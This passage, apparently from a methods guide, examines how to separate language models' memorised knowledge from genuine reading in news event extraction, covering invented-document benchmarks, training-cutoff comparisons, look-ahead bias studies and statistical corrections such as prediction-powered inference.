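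The replacement facts must be consistent with one another. If an article reports fourteen casualties (nine injured and five dead), the new numbers must still add up. Dates must stay in order, and the word for a country's people must match its new name. The editor also has to remove descriptions that identify the event, such as "the deadliest attack since independence".

Careless replacement can damage the text and make a model seem to rely on memory more than it does. Uddin and colleagues used exact matching to replace the correct answers in their texts, and the main person's name in both the texts and the questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from between 66% and 80% to between 32% and 46%. They note that this is close to its accuracy without any text, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. But a model can't remember which invented club an invented footballer played for, so GPT-4 must have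 read or guessed the answers it got right after the replacement. Replacement could also have lowered accuracy by making the text incoherent, for example if a full name was changed but a later mention of the surname was not. The researchers checked by hand and found few such cases.

### Real documents and their invented twins

The most careful test of this kind is *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026), which starts with 100 documents on famous subjects. Most are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, but one of the nine themes uses news reports of public attacks. Each document has 12 questions, 1,200 in all. Some ask for a fact stated in the text and are the closest to extraction. Others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or some other inference.

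For each type, the answer to one question changes when the names and numbers change, the answer to another stays the same, and a third question has no answer in the document. The researchers made ten invented versions of every document and ran nine models on all of them. In the prompt, they told the models to use only the document.

The next table covers the extractive questions whose answers change. Its accuracies, in percent, are calculated from the differences and the numbers of wrong answers that Tighidet and colleagues report.

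| Model | Real documents | Invented documents | Drop | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 97.0 | 87.7 | 9.3 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100.0 | 92.2 | 7.8 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0 | 92.0 | 7.0 | Yes |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 93.0 | 87.0 | 6.0 | No |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0 | 94.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.0 | 94.8 | 4.2 | Yes |
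| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 3.1 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 96.1 | 1.9 | No |

All nine models did worse on the invented documents than on the real ones, six of them significantly. Seven models scored 98% or more on the real documents, which made the task look almost solved. GPT-OSS 120B made no mistakes on the real documents but got about one answer in thirteen wrong on the invented ones.

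Across all 12 kinds of question, the drop ranged from 1.3 points for Gemma to 5.3 for OLMo Think. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Llama fell only 1.4 points overall, but it scored just 76.9% on the invented documents.

Models rarely erred by ignoring the invented text and repeating the real fact. On questions that required reasoning, between 1.0% and 3.2% of each model's wrong answers matched the real-world fact, and on extractive questions no more than 1.0% did.

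This alone doesn't rule out recall, because the invented documents also lacked the real names that might trigger it. So Tighidet and colleagues ran four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Only 2.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on reasoning questions repeated the real fact. Copying from memory is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, although this follow-up didn't cover extractive questions. Familiar material seems to help a model work with the text in some less direct way, which the researchers couldn't identify.

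### Are invented names just harder to process?

A model may have difficulty with a name such as "Tarvien Molquesp", from one of the invented documents, even if memory plays no part. Models split unusual words into many small pieces, which could make the words harder to track through a text or copy correctly. A few replacements may also have left contradictions that the annotators missed.

Some of the results count against this explanation. The same invented documents came with extractive questions whose answers had not changed. Accuracy on those questions fell by at most 3.3 points, and the drop was significant for only two models, so most models could still locate answers in the text. But none of these questions had an invented name or number as its answer.

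Changing only the numbers and dates gives better evidence, because a different year or total doesn't look odd. On 400 questions whose answers stayed the same, Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed, which strange names can't explain, and 1.7 points when only the names changed. OLMo Instruct did the reverse, losing 0.6 and 3.8 points.

Other evidence gives less support to memory as the explanation. If familiarity with particular names drove the effect, documents with the most common names should have had the largest drops. For OLMo Think, whose training data are public, the correlation between how common the names were and the drop was −0.10, which is consistent with zero. However, all 100 documents are about famous subjects, so they differ little in how well known their subjects are.

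The researchers also replaced only some of the names and numbers in each document. Accuracy fell as more were replaced, was lowest when 50% to 80% had changed, then recovered slightly for six of the seven models with full results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real documents, 91.9% with 80% of the names and numbers replaced, and 92.3% with all of them replaced.

Strange names alone would not explain the recovery in accuracy, because accuracy should keep falling as more of them appear. A half-changed document may be harder because its subject still matches the model's training data while some of its facts conflict with that data. The recovery is weak evidence, however, because it was less than one point for every model. Replacing everything is safer for a test of unfamiliar events.

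The monitoring group could check for the effect of strange names by also replacing the facts in articles from after the model's cutoff. Suppose replacement lowers accuracy from 0.91 to 0.86 on attacks from 2017, and from 0.84 to 0.82 on attacks from 2026. The 2026 attacks aren't in the model's training data, so the two-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the invented text is to process. The other three points of the 2017 drop would then come from the model's familiarity with the events. This assumes that replacement damages both sets of articles equally.

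Replacement takes a lot of work. An AI agent drafted the annotations for *MemoReason*, but 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them and corrected almost half of the questions and answers. At two hours per document, 300 news articles would take 600 hours. A record with six fields may need less checking than 12 questions, but the group should probably start with a sample of 50 to 100 articles.

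### News events that never happened

Another option is to invent the events. For *NeoQA*, GPT-4o wrote 15 storylines of ten events each and 1,800 news articles about them, in styles from neutral to sensational. Software checked the invented names against Wikipedia and picked each next event at random from several candidates, which made a story less likely to follow a real one under different names. Unlike recent news, these events won't become general knowledge that later models learn in training, although the articles themselves could still leak into training data.

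Glockner and colleagues found that models often answered questions when the articles lacked the necessary facts. GPT-4 Turbo got 88% of the two-fact questions right when it had all the articles. When the researchers removed articles with a necessary fact, it recognised only 25% of the time that it couldn't answer.

No model could remember these events, so memory can't be the cause. A model can also fill a gap with whatever the rest of the text suggests. If the monitoring group finds a death toll in a record but not in the article, it shouldn't assume that the model recalled it from the news.

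*NeoQA* uses invented news articles, so it can test how well models read without any memory of the events. It can't show how much memory adds, because it doesn't pair each invented article with a comparable real one. GPT-4o wrote the articles, and its prose may be easier to follow than a regional newspaper's.

### Articles from after the cutoff

The simplest way to find events absent from a model's training data is to wait for new ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) introduced the use of the training cutoff as a natural experiment, comparing performance before and after it. A group using this test labels articles from both sides of the cutoff and runs the same prompt on each set. The newer set gives an estimate of accuracy without recall of the events, but it becomes less useful when the group switches to a model trained on more recent text.

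Because cutoffs are imprecise, the two sets should be far apart in time. GPT-4 Turbo's stated cutoff was December 2023, but when Glockner and colleagues gave it weekly news quizzes without any articles, its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023.

Even with a reliable date, a before-and-after comparison can wrongly suggest that a model memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five leading models to forecast events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could be in the training data. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which auditors usually take as a sign of memorised answers.

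The likely reason is that a model has more background knowledge of the period just before its cutoff, and this knowledge becomes less useful over time. The same could happen on a smaller scale in extraction if a model's training data covers the armed groups of 2025 but not those of 2026.

A flat result doesn't prove that memory had no effect either. Zhang and Stadie show that scores alone can't identify how much memory contributes. Applied to accuracy, their argument means that, without further assumptions, memory could account for anything from none to all of a model's 0.92 score on old articles. Labelling more articles of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. The group needs an outside reference, such as the invented versions of its articles or a second model.

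### Two models on the same articles

When two models have different training cutoffs, researchers can compare how much each model's accuracy changes on articles published between the two dates. This method is called difference-in-differences. For example, the older model's cutoff might be in early 2023 and the newer model's in early 2025.

| Model | 2022 articles | 2024 articles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
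| Older | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Newer | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

Both models had seen text from 2022, but only the newer one had seen text from 2024. Its two-point drop suggests that the 2024 articles are slightly harder. Subtracting it from the older model's drop gives

$$(0.92 - 0.84) - (0.93 - 0.91) = 0.06$$

so six of the eight points that the older model lost are tied to its lack of exposure to text from 2024. Exposure covers more than memories of particular events. It also includes knowing that a militia exists or what a new nickname means.

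The calculation assumes that, if both models had seen text from 2024, their accuracy would have fallen by the same amount. One model can be better overall, because a constant difference cancels out, but harder articles must lower both models' accuracy equally. If the newer model is better at reading long or confusing reports, it will lose less accuracy on the 2024 articles for that reason, and the six-point estimate will be too high.

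*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the same method to measure what models memorise during training, and relies on a similar assumption about trends. Zhang and Stadie show how the estimate can change when that assumption fails. They tested whether Qwen3.5 35B had an unfair advantage on older forecasting questions. They found no significant advantage when they used GPT-5 as the comparison model, which they chose because its performance followed a similar pattern over time. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimated advantage rose to 0.055.

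The group can check the assumption by comparing the two models on articles from 2020 and 2022, which could have been in both models' training data. The same calculation should then give roughly zero. If it gives four points, changes in the news affect the two models differently, and the group shouldn't trust the six-point result.

The test also needs enough articles, because its result combines four uncertain scores. If the models' errors were unrelated, the margin of error would be about eight points with 200 articles per period, each about a different event, and about four and a half points with 680. The actual margin should be smaller because both models read the same articles, and a clustered bootstrap can measure it.

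An existing test set may not have a suitable pair of models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 standard tests, and for nine of the tests, no model had a cutoff before the test's release. News is easier to use because testers can choose articles dated between two models' cutoffs.

Two versions of the same model can differ greatly in what they recall. Uddin and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-4, with training cutoffs in September 2021 and December 2023, questions about the state of the world in 2023. When neither version was given any articles, the newer one answered at least twice as many questions correctly as the older one in each of the three question sets.

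The difference may be much smaller when the models are given a text to read. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that seven models gave to the same company calls. Models with similar cutoffs didn't produce more similar scores than other models did. In a difference-in-differences test, DeepSeek's scores moved 0.020 further from the other models' scores than expected, compared with an average deviation of 0.46. The test found no change for Qwen. Scoring calls is closer to extraction than forecasting is, but the study measured disagreement between models, not accuracy.

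### Look-ahead bias in finance

Finance researchers have studied recall closely because it can make a trading strategy look profitable when it isn't. They often test a model by asking it to predict share prices from old headlines. If the model learned in training what happened next, a problem they call look-ahead bias, its success is weak evidence of how well it would predict future prices.

These studies concern forecasting from text rather than extraction. Memory can add much more to a forecast, because a headline doesn't contain the next day's share price, whereas in extraction the answer is in the article. The size of the bias found in finance therefore doesn't carry over to event records, but the same methods can be used to test them.

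Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use a version of the no-document test. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date and ask whether its share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They then add the probabilities that the model assigns to the two definite answers:

$$\text{recall score} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

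On 28 July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company and that date, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. On average, the recall score was well above zero for the years before the model's cutoff in December 2023 and fell almost to zero the year after. This drop is good evidence that the score reflects exposure in training, but the score measures the model's confidence in an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

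The researchers then found that the model's forecasts from headlines worked better when the recall score was high. A recall score one standard deviation higher strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. This relationship disappeared after the cutoff. In a second test, the model predicted companies' investment from their earnings calls, and the increase was about 12%.

The monitoring group could similarly calculate a recall score for each event and check whether extraction is more accurate when the score is high. It would have to compare articles of similar length and clarity. Running the same check on events after the cutoff would help confirm the result.

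Hiding names is the usual way to reduce look-ahead bias, but Gao and colleagues warn that it removes only some of the cues that trigger recall. A model could probably still recognise Kodak from a report that a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients had tripled a company's share price. Changing "Boko Haram" to "Armed Group A" wouldn't disguise a report that gunmen had abducted more than 200 schoolgirls from a boarding school in Nigeria. Because names also carry useful information, a fall in accuracy after masking doesn't show whether the model had relied on recall or lost information it needed to understand the text.

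A test of overall performance may miss memory that affects only part of the result. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) compared predictions based on two models' numerical representations of headlines. Llama 2's advantage over the older model RoBERTa came mainly from persistent information about each company, and this part of the advantage largely disappeared by Llama 2's cutoff in September 2022, which memory could explain. Most of the short-term predictive power came from the type of event in the headline, so a check on overall short-term performance might not have detected this pattern. The monitoring group should therefore test event type, attacker and death toll separately.

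### Models trained only on text up to a date

The cleanest comparison uses models that have never seen text from after their cutoff dates. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours to train on a single high-end chip. The training pages are dated by when software collected them, which keeps later pages out, although many of the pages are older than their collection date.

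The researchers classified 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. With a model trained only on text from before the headline's year, a rating one standard deviation better predicted a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). With the 2024 model, which was trained on text published after most of the headlines, the predicted return was 33.0 basis points higher.

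Yan and colleagues also measured what the 2024 model's ratings added to those of the date-limited models, and found a premium of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. This probably overstates look-ahead bias, because two imperfect readings of a headline usually predict better than one, even if neither model was trained on later data. A second date-limited model might also have earned a premium. The difference between 28.3 and 33.0 is a simpler estimate of the bias, though it would also include any general improvement in the 2024 model.

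To test extraction, the group could run the 2016 and 2024 models on the same articles from 2017, and on articles from before 2016 as a check. But models this small would probably struggle to fill in a whole record. The 2024 model scored 23.7% on a common four-option knowledge test, about the same as guessing, and both models were trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. The results might also be weak evidence about the much larger model the group uses.

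Continuing to train an existing open model on newer text, as in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. This produces two versions of one model with different cutoffs. However, 60% to 70% of the pages in the newer data came from web addresses already included in earlier collections. Five of the six models also improved on questions about events before their original cutoffs, so a difference between versions wouldn't come only from new events.

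Zhang and Stadie avoided this problem by training two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens of text. The news-style documents added for one copy gave the outcomes of events, while those added for the other left them out. The copy that had seen the outcomes did better only on questions covered by those documents, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question. A similar pair of models, one trained with the attackers and death tolls and one without, would let the monitoring group measure memory of events directly.

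Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and adjust its output as it writes. They train one small model on the information to be forgotten and another on the information to be kept. Each model gives every possible next word a score, and the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{keep}} - s_{\text{forget}})$$

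*α* sets the strength of the adjustment. If the "forget" model gives a high probability to a company's name and the "keep" model doesn't, the adjustment makes the large model less likely to output that name. The method greatly reduced a model's recall of company takeovers. It can go wrong when the small models use a different output format from the large one, which is a real risk with structured records. It could also suppress a correct answer that appears in both the article and the material to be forgotten.

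### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest test to run adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to act as if its knowledge ended on a certain date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well three models follow such an instruction. In their hardest test, the model had to work out what would have seemed likely without a later event. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 39% of the questions, GPT-4o on 51% and GPT-OSS 120B on 62%.

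Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate to 25%, perhaps because the model brought up the forbidden facts while reasoning. Asking the model instead to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date raised the three success rates to 59%, 66% and 70%.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama about 900 historical events that it could date correctly, but told it to assume a knowledge cutoff no later than the year of the event. The correct answer was then that the event had not happened. Llama gave that answer 72% of the time with the basic instruction. Step-by-step thinking helped on this simpler task, raising the rate to 82%, while the better method reached 90%.

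For extraction, it makes more sense to tell the model to use only the article, but the models in *MemoReason* did worse on invented documents even with that instruction. The monitoring group can run its prompt with and without the instruction on articles from before and after the model's training cutoff. If the answers change mainly on the older articles, the model was probably using memory. If nothing changes, the group can't tell whether the model was already relying on the text or didn't follow the instruction.

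## Explaining a drop in accuracy and correcting for it

The monitoring group needs to know what caused a transfer gap before it chooses a remedy. The label mix is the easiest cause to check, because the check uses only labels the group already has.

### Scores at a common label mix

Suppose a model names the right event type for 95% of articles about protests and 70% of articles about attacks. Protests make up 80% of the original articles but only 40% of the new ones. Its accuracy on the two sets is then

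$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.80$$

The model is just as good at each event type as before. The whole ten-point gap comes from the larger share of attacks.

Usually accuracy within each type changes too. To separate the two effects, the group can compute accuracy for each event type in each set, then average the results with the same weights for both sets. Suppose the model is right on 93% of the new protests and 64% of the new attacks. Its raw accuracy on the new articles is 0.756, a gap of 14.4 points. At a common mix, the gap is much smaller:

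| Protests / attacks | Original articles | New articles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 (original mix) | 0.900 | 0.872 | 2.8 |
| 64 / 36 (shared mix) | 0.860 | 0.826 | 3.4 |
| 40 / 60 (new mix) | 0.800 | 0.756 | 4.4 |

Lower accuracy within event types therefore explains about three or four points of the 14.4-point drop, and the change in the mix of event types explains the rest. The split depends on how the event types are weighted, because accuracy fell more on attacks than on protests. Weighting by the new mix is most useful for a group that wants to know how much accuracy it could recover on the articles it will process.

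The 64/36 mix follows a formula from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) that gives the most weight to cases common in both sets. Their method divides a drop in accuracy into three parts, each with its own remedy. In their example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the people for whom the model was already less accurate, retraining with more weight on such people may help. If similar people have different job prospects in the two states, the developers need new labels or more information about each person. If Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in the training data, the developers should collect examples of them.

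Standardising makes scores less certain when an event type is rare. Only 136 of the 680 original articles are about attacks, and reweighting them to 60% of the score raises the score's margin of error from about two points to nearly five. LEMONADE's Korean articles are an extreme case because all but six have the same event type. If the standard mix had 50% other events, those six would determine half the score.

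### Precision when relevant articles are rare

F1 needs a different adjustment, because precision depends on how many relevant articles there are to find. If a share *π* of the articles is relevant, and the model flags a fraction *r* of those and a fraction *f* of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

In the earlier example of this effect, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.49 when the share of relevant articles fell from 50% to 5%, although *r* stayed at 0.90 and *f* at 0.05. To compare two sets fairly, the group can measure *r* and *f* in each and compute both precisions with the same *π*.

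The formula also shows that the model would have to cut its false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.5% to reach a precision of 0.90 when only 5% of articles are relevant. It may be easier to have a person check the flagged articles. Out of 1,000 articles, the model flags about 93, of which 45 are relevant. A reviewer could remove the false ones by reading less than a tenth of the total, but would not find the five relevant articles that the model missed.

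### Dividing the monitoring group's gap

Suppose the group has now labelled 680 articles in each of five cells, with each article about a different event and the same mix of labels in every cell.

| Articles | Accuracy | Drop in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, national, 2015–2019 | 0.90 | | |
| Spanish, national, 2015–2019 | 0.86 | 4 | ±3.4 |
| English, regional, 2015–2019 | 0.87 | 3 | ±3.4 |
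| English, national, 2026 | 0.85 | 5 | ±3.5 |
| Spanish, regional, 2026 | 0.74 | 16 | ±4.0 |

Changing only the language lowers accuracy by 4 points, changing only the outlet by 3, and changing only the year by 5. Beyond these 12 points, accuracy falls by another 4 only when the changes are combined, as they would be for a nickname that only Spanish regional papers use.

Those last 4 points are the least certain part of the result. The estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points because it combines the errors of all five cells, so there may be no extra loss. The group would need about 2,200 articles per cell to reduce the margin to 4 points.

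To locate the extra loss, the group labels the three remaining cells. Suppose accuracy is 0.79 when language and outlet change together, a drop of 11 points instead of the expected 7, while the other two pairs show no extra loss. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides losses like this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. Language would then account for 6 points, outlet for 5 and year for 5. The most useful finding is missing from this split: the group needs examples from Spanish regional papers, because examples from Spanish national papers or English regional ones might not help with the extra 4 points.

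### Sorting the errors

Someone has to read the errors to find out what the group should change in its system, because knowing that the outlet matters isn't enough. The invented Dorvale record contained three kinds of error: a blank date (a missed item), "Market traders" for "Traders" (a wrong boundary) and an attacker that the article didn't identify (an unsupported value). Calling the attack a battle would have been a fourth kind, a wrong type.

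The group should count each kind in both the original and the new articles. Suppose it finds these numbers of errors per 100 articles:

| Error | Original | New | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed item | 12 | 31 | Check that the software collected the whole article, then add examples from regional papers |
| Wrong boundary | 20 | 22 | Add a rule on how long the answer should be, or score partial matches |
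| Wrong type | 10 | 26 | Clarify the definitions of the types it confuses, with examples |
| Unsupported value | 5 | 14 | Require a quotation and allow "unknown" |

Wrong boundaries are the most common error on the original articles, but they explain almost none of the drop in accuracy. Someone who read only the new articles could waste time on boundary errors.

The same kind of error can have different causes. If a model names an attacker that the article doesn't support, it may have misread the article or remembered the name from its training. Asking the model the same question without the article can show whether it could have remembered the name. Sometimes the error comes from unclear instructions. In the terrorism reports that Gu and colleagues studied, experts accepted only about 40% of the model's suggestions for the location, far fewer than for the country. The prompt didn't say whether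 "location" meant a region or a single building, while "country" has one clear meaning.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Clearer definitions** help most when event types are easy to confuse. When He and colleagues gave models a fuller codebook, mean macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.808 for choosing among four groups of events, but only from 0.893 to 0.914 for telling cooperation from conflict. One added rule classifies a promise of aid as an agreement and its delivery as aid. Telling the models to reason step by step did not improve on short definitions alone.

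**Labelled examples from the new material** can go into training or into the prompt. Fine-tuning on about 200 LEMONADE articles roughly matched the best zero-shot system. Putting examples in the prompt has less predictable effects. It improved results for political violence in Pakistan but sometimes increased errors for Cameroon. The monitoring group should take its examples from Spanish regional papers and test the system on other articles. Suppose this raises its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.83.

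**Splitting round-ups** into single-event passages can help when a model mixes up events. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini decide which articles described the same event, and F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.63 when they split long round-ups first.

**Requiring a quotation** means that the model must return the passage supporting each value. Software can then check that the passage appears in the article, but it can't easily check whether the passage supports the value. For example, "The Kesh Liberation Front denied involvement" is a quotation from the Dorvale report, but it doesn't show that the group was the attacker. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the tests by Sun, Bai and Dredze, memory interfered little when models copied sentences, but they don't show that asking for a quotation makes the extracted value more accurate.

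**Abstention** means letting the model answer "unknown". Megahed and colleagues give the example of a maintenance report that says a motor overheated but not why. The model should give the cause as unknown instead of guessing that the cooling system failed. But in the study by Gu and colleagues, models recognised only a minority of missing details, and for most models only about half of the "not available" answers were right. Allowing "unknown" can discard true values as well as prevent false ones. A confidence threshold is an alternative, but the group would need to set it on the new articles, since a threshold that worked in Nigeria let through far more errors in Cameroon.

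**Human review** is the most reliable remedy if the reviewers are careful and know the codebook. In a study by Gu and colleagues, showing experts the model's suggestions reduced their coding time by 25%. Cheaper reviewers may not help, since the 165 crowd workers Nakamura and colleagues recruited agreed with the researchers substantially less often than the language models did.

Reviewing every record is wasteful when the texts are simple and uniform. In the study by Megahed and colleagues, four reviewers checked what two small models had extracted from 30 car recall notices, and 98.6% of their 720 ratings were fully correct. For regional news, the group could have a person check any record that involves a new actor or lacks a valid quotation, and any on which two models disagree.

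### Correcting totals when the model is still imperfect

A group that only needs totals doesn't have to fix every record. It can estimate how far the model's errors push the total up or down, then correct the total by that amount.

Suppose the model marks 30% of 50,000 articles as reports of protests. Coders label 500 of these articles, chosen at random, and find that the model wrongly flagged 40 and missed 10. The model therefore disagrees with the coders on 10% of the sample and overstates the share of protest reports by 6 percentage points. The corrected share is 24%, or about 12,000 articles instead of 15,000.

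To find the margin of error, count each false flag as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct answer as 0. These values have an average of 0.06 and a variance of 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, so the margin is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.0964}{500}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend to medians and regressions. Their formula has a second term for cases where the 50,000 articles are themselves a sample from something larger. Here it would add less than a tenth of a point.

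Using only the 500 hand labels would give a margin of 3.7 points, and the group would need about 950 to reduce it to 2.7. The number of labels saved depends on the quality of the model. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with a model's help and 449 without it. For a question about gene activity, they needed 764 labels with a model's help and 900 without it.

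Adding a poor model's labels can make the estimate worse than using hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. The table shows margins of error in percentage points for the protest example, with the same 6-point excess in both columns.

| Method, with 500 hand labels | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 25% |
|---|---|---|
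| Hand labels only | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Full correction | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Weighted correction | 2.4 | 3.5 |

These methods assume that the hand-labelled articles come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody used them to train the model or adjust the prompt. If someone had, the model would probably make fewer errors on them than on the other 49,500, and the correction would be too small.

#### Choosing which articles to label

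A random sample contains few examples of a rare event. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers label some kinds of articles more often than others. They must know each article's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero for any article. Each article then gets an adjusted label:

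$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} + \frac{R}{\pi}(y - \hat{y})$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted label, *y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the article and 0 otherwise, and *π* is now the article's chance of selection. Suppose the prediction is "protest" (1), the human label is "no protest" (0) and the chance of selection was 2%. The adjusted label is 1 − 1/0.02 = −49. This value is meaningless for a single article, but in a total it cancels the predictions for 49 similar articles that nobody checked. The adjusted labels are therefore useful for totals and statistical analysis, but not for correcting individual records.

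In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a regression using labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that, without correction, contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used 100 hand labels to estimate how common each label was in existing datasets. On a misinformation task, the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points and its confidence interval almost never contained the true share, while the corrected interval contained it 96% of the time.

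Correction didn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. On an emotion-labelling task, the typical error was 2.9 points without correction and 3.2 with it, because correcting with a sample of 100 added more error from noise than it removed from bias. The uncorrected intervals were still misleading, since they contained the true value only 67% of the time.

#### Comparing regions or periods

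Subtracting one overall error isn't enough when the model's error differs between the groups being compared. Suppose the model marks 20% of articles in one region and 30% in another as reporting protests. Hand labels show that the first figure is 2 points too high and the second 8 points too high. The correct figures are then 18% and 22%, so the real difference is 4 points instead of 10.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to regression. They show that even a highly accurate model can produce a wrong result if its errors are related to the variables in the analysis. Researchers should hand-label a random part of their own collection, measure how the errors vary with those variables, and subtract that effect from the result.

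They tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for 250 of them. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased with every model and prompt, and results were similar with 125 labels. Without correction, changing the model or prompt produced markedly different estimates.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, are more cautious about small samples. They compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning on four datasets and found that both became unstable below 200 expert labels. They estimated five numbers at once, which takes more data than estimating a single share. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but on one dataset did worse than using the expert labels alone. A group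 that wants a simple total can start with a few hundred labels, but one that wants to compare several regions or causes should plan for more.

Baumann and colleagues found 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling texts in social science, and 48 of them disregarded validation. Baumann and colleagues recommend using only the human labels when a false discovery would be the worst outcome.

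All these corrections treat the human labels as true. If coders disagree about what counts as a protest, the margin of error doesn't include that uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead, using disagreement between models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous.

### Why a correction may not transfer

The correction of 6 points applies only to the articles it came from. In that sample, the model flagged about 92% of the articles about protests and 10.5% of the others. If those rates stay the same the following year but the share of articles about protests falls from 24% to 5%, the model will flag 14.6% of all articles. Subtracting 6 points gives 8.6%, far above the true 5%.

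If only the label mix has changed, the group can use the two rates instead of the fixed correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.146 - 0.105}{0.917 - 0.105} \approx 0.05$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a version of this method to count plankton in underwater images from 2014, with labels from 2013. It worked because what changed was mainly how common plankton were. Between two newspapers or two years of news, *r* and *f* are likely to change as well. If *f* rose from 10.5% to 13%, the formula would give 7.9% instead of 5%.

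Old corrections can also fail because a model may have memorized facts from its training data. If those facts cover many attacks from 2017, the model may make few errors on articles about them, and a correction based on those articles would be too small for articles from 2026.

Egami and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where researchers can't label articles from the population they want to study. Prediction-powered inference can handle some changes in the inputs by reweighting the labelled articles, but researchers would have to know how much the share of each kind of article had changed. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing versions have no general strategy for such shifts, and proposes one for yes-or-no classifiers. That strategy still can't detect a change in what the labels mean.

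Labels from the new material are therefore hard to avoid, but the group can use them twice. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that a correction with new labels remains valid when the model comes from a different setting, but becomes less precise if the model fits the new setting badly. They therefore use the same labels to adapt the model as well. For example, the group could divide its 500 articles into five parts, adapt the model on four, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until it has measured errors on every part. Each version of the model is then tested only on articles it hasn't learned from. With enough data, the best combination of the original and adapted predictions gives an estimate at least as precise as one from hand labels alone.

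### When to check again

A correction also becomes outdated when the model or the news changes. The group could use this schedule:

| When | What to label or run | What to do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Label 100 random new articles | Update the correction, using the latest 500 labels |
| After a change of model or prompt | Run the old and new versions on the latest 500 labelled articles | Compare them article by article and calculate a new correction |
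| After a major event | Label at least 200 articles published since it began | Correct the periods before and after separately |
| Before adding an outlet or language | Label a random sample from it | Give it its own correction |

With accuracy around 0.83, a monthly sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven points, so it can reveal a serious failure but not a small decline. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Lowering the chance per check to 1% reduces this to 11%. Between samples, the group can watch for sudden changes in the share of blank fields or of each event type, which requires no labelling.

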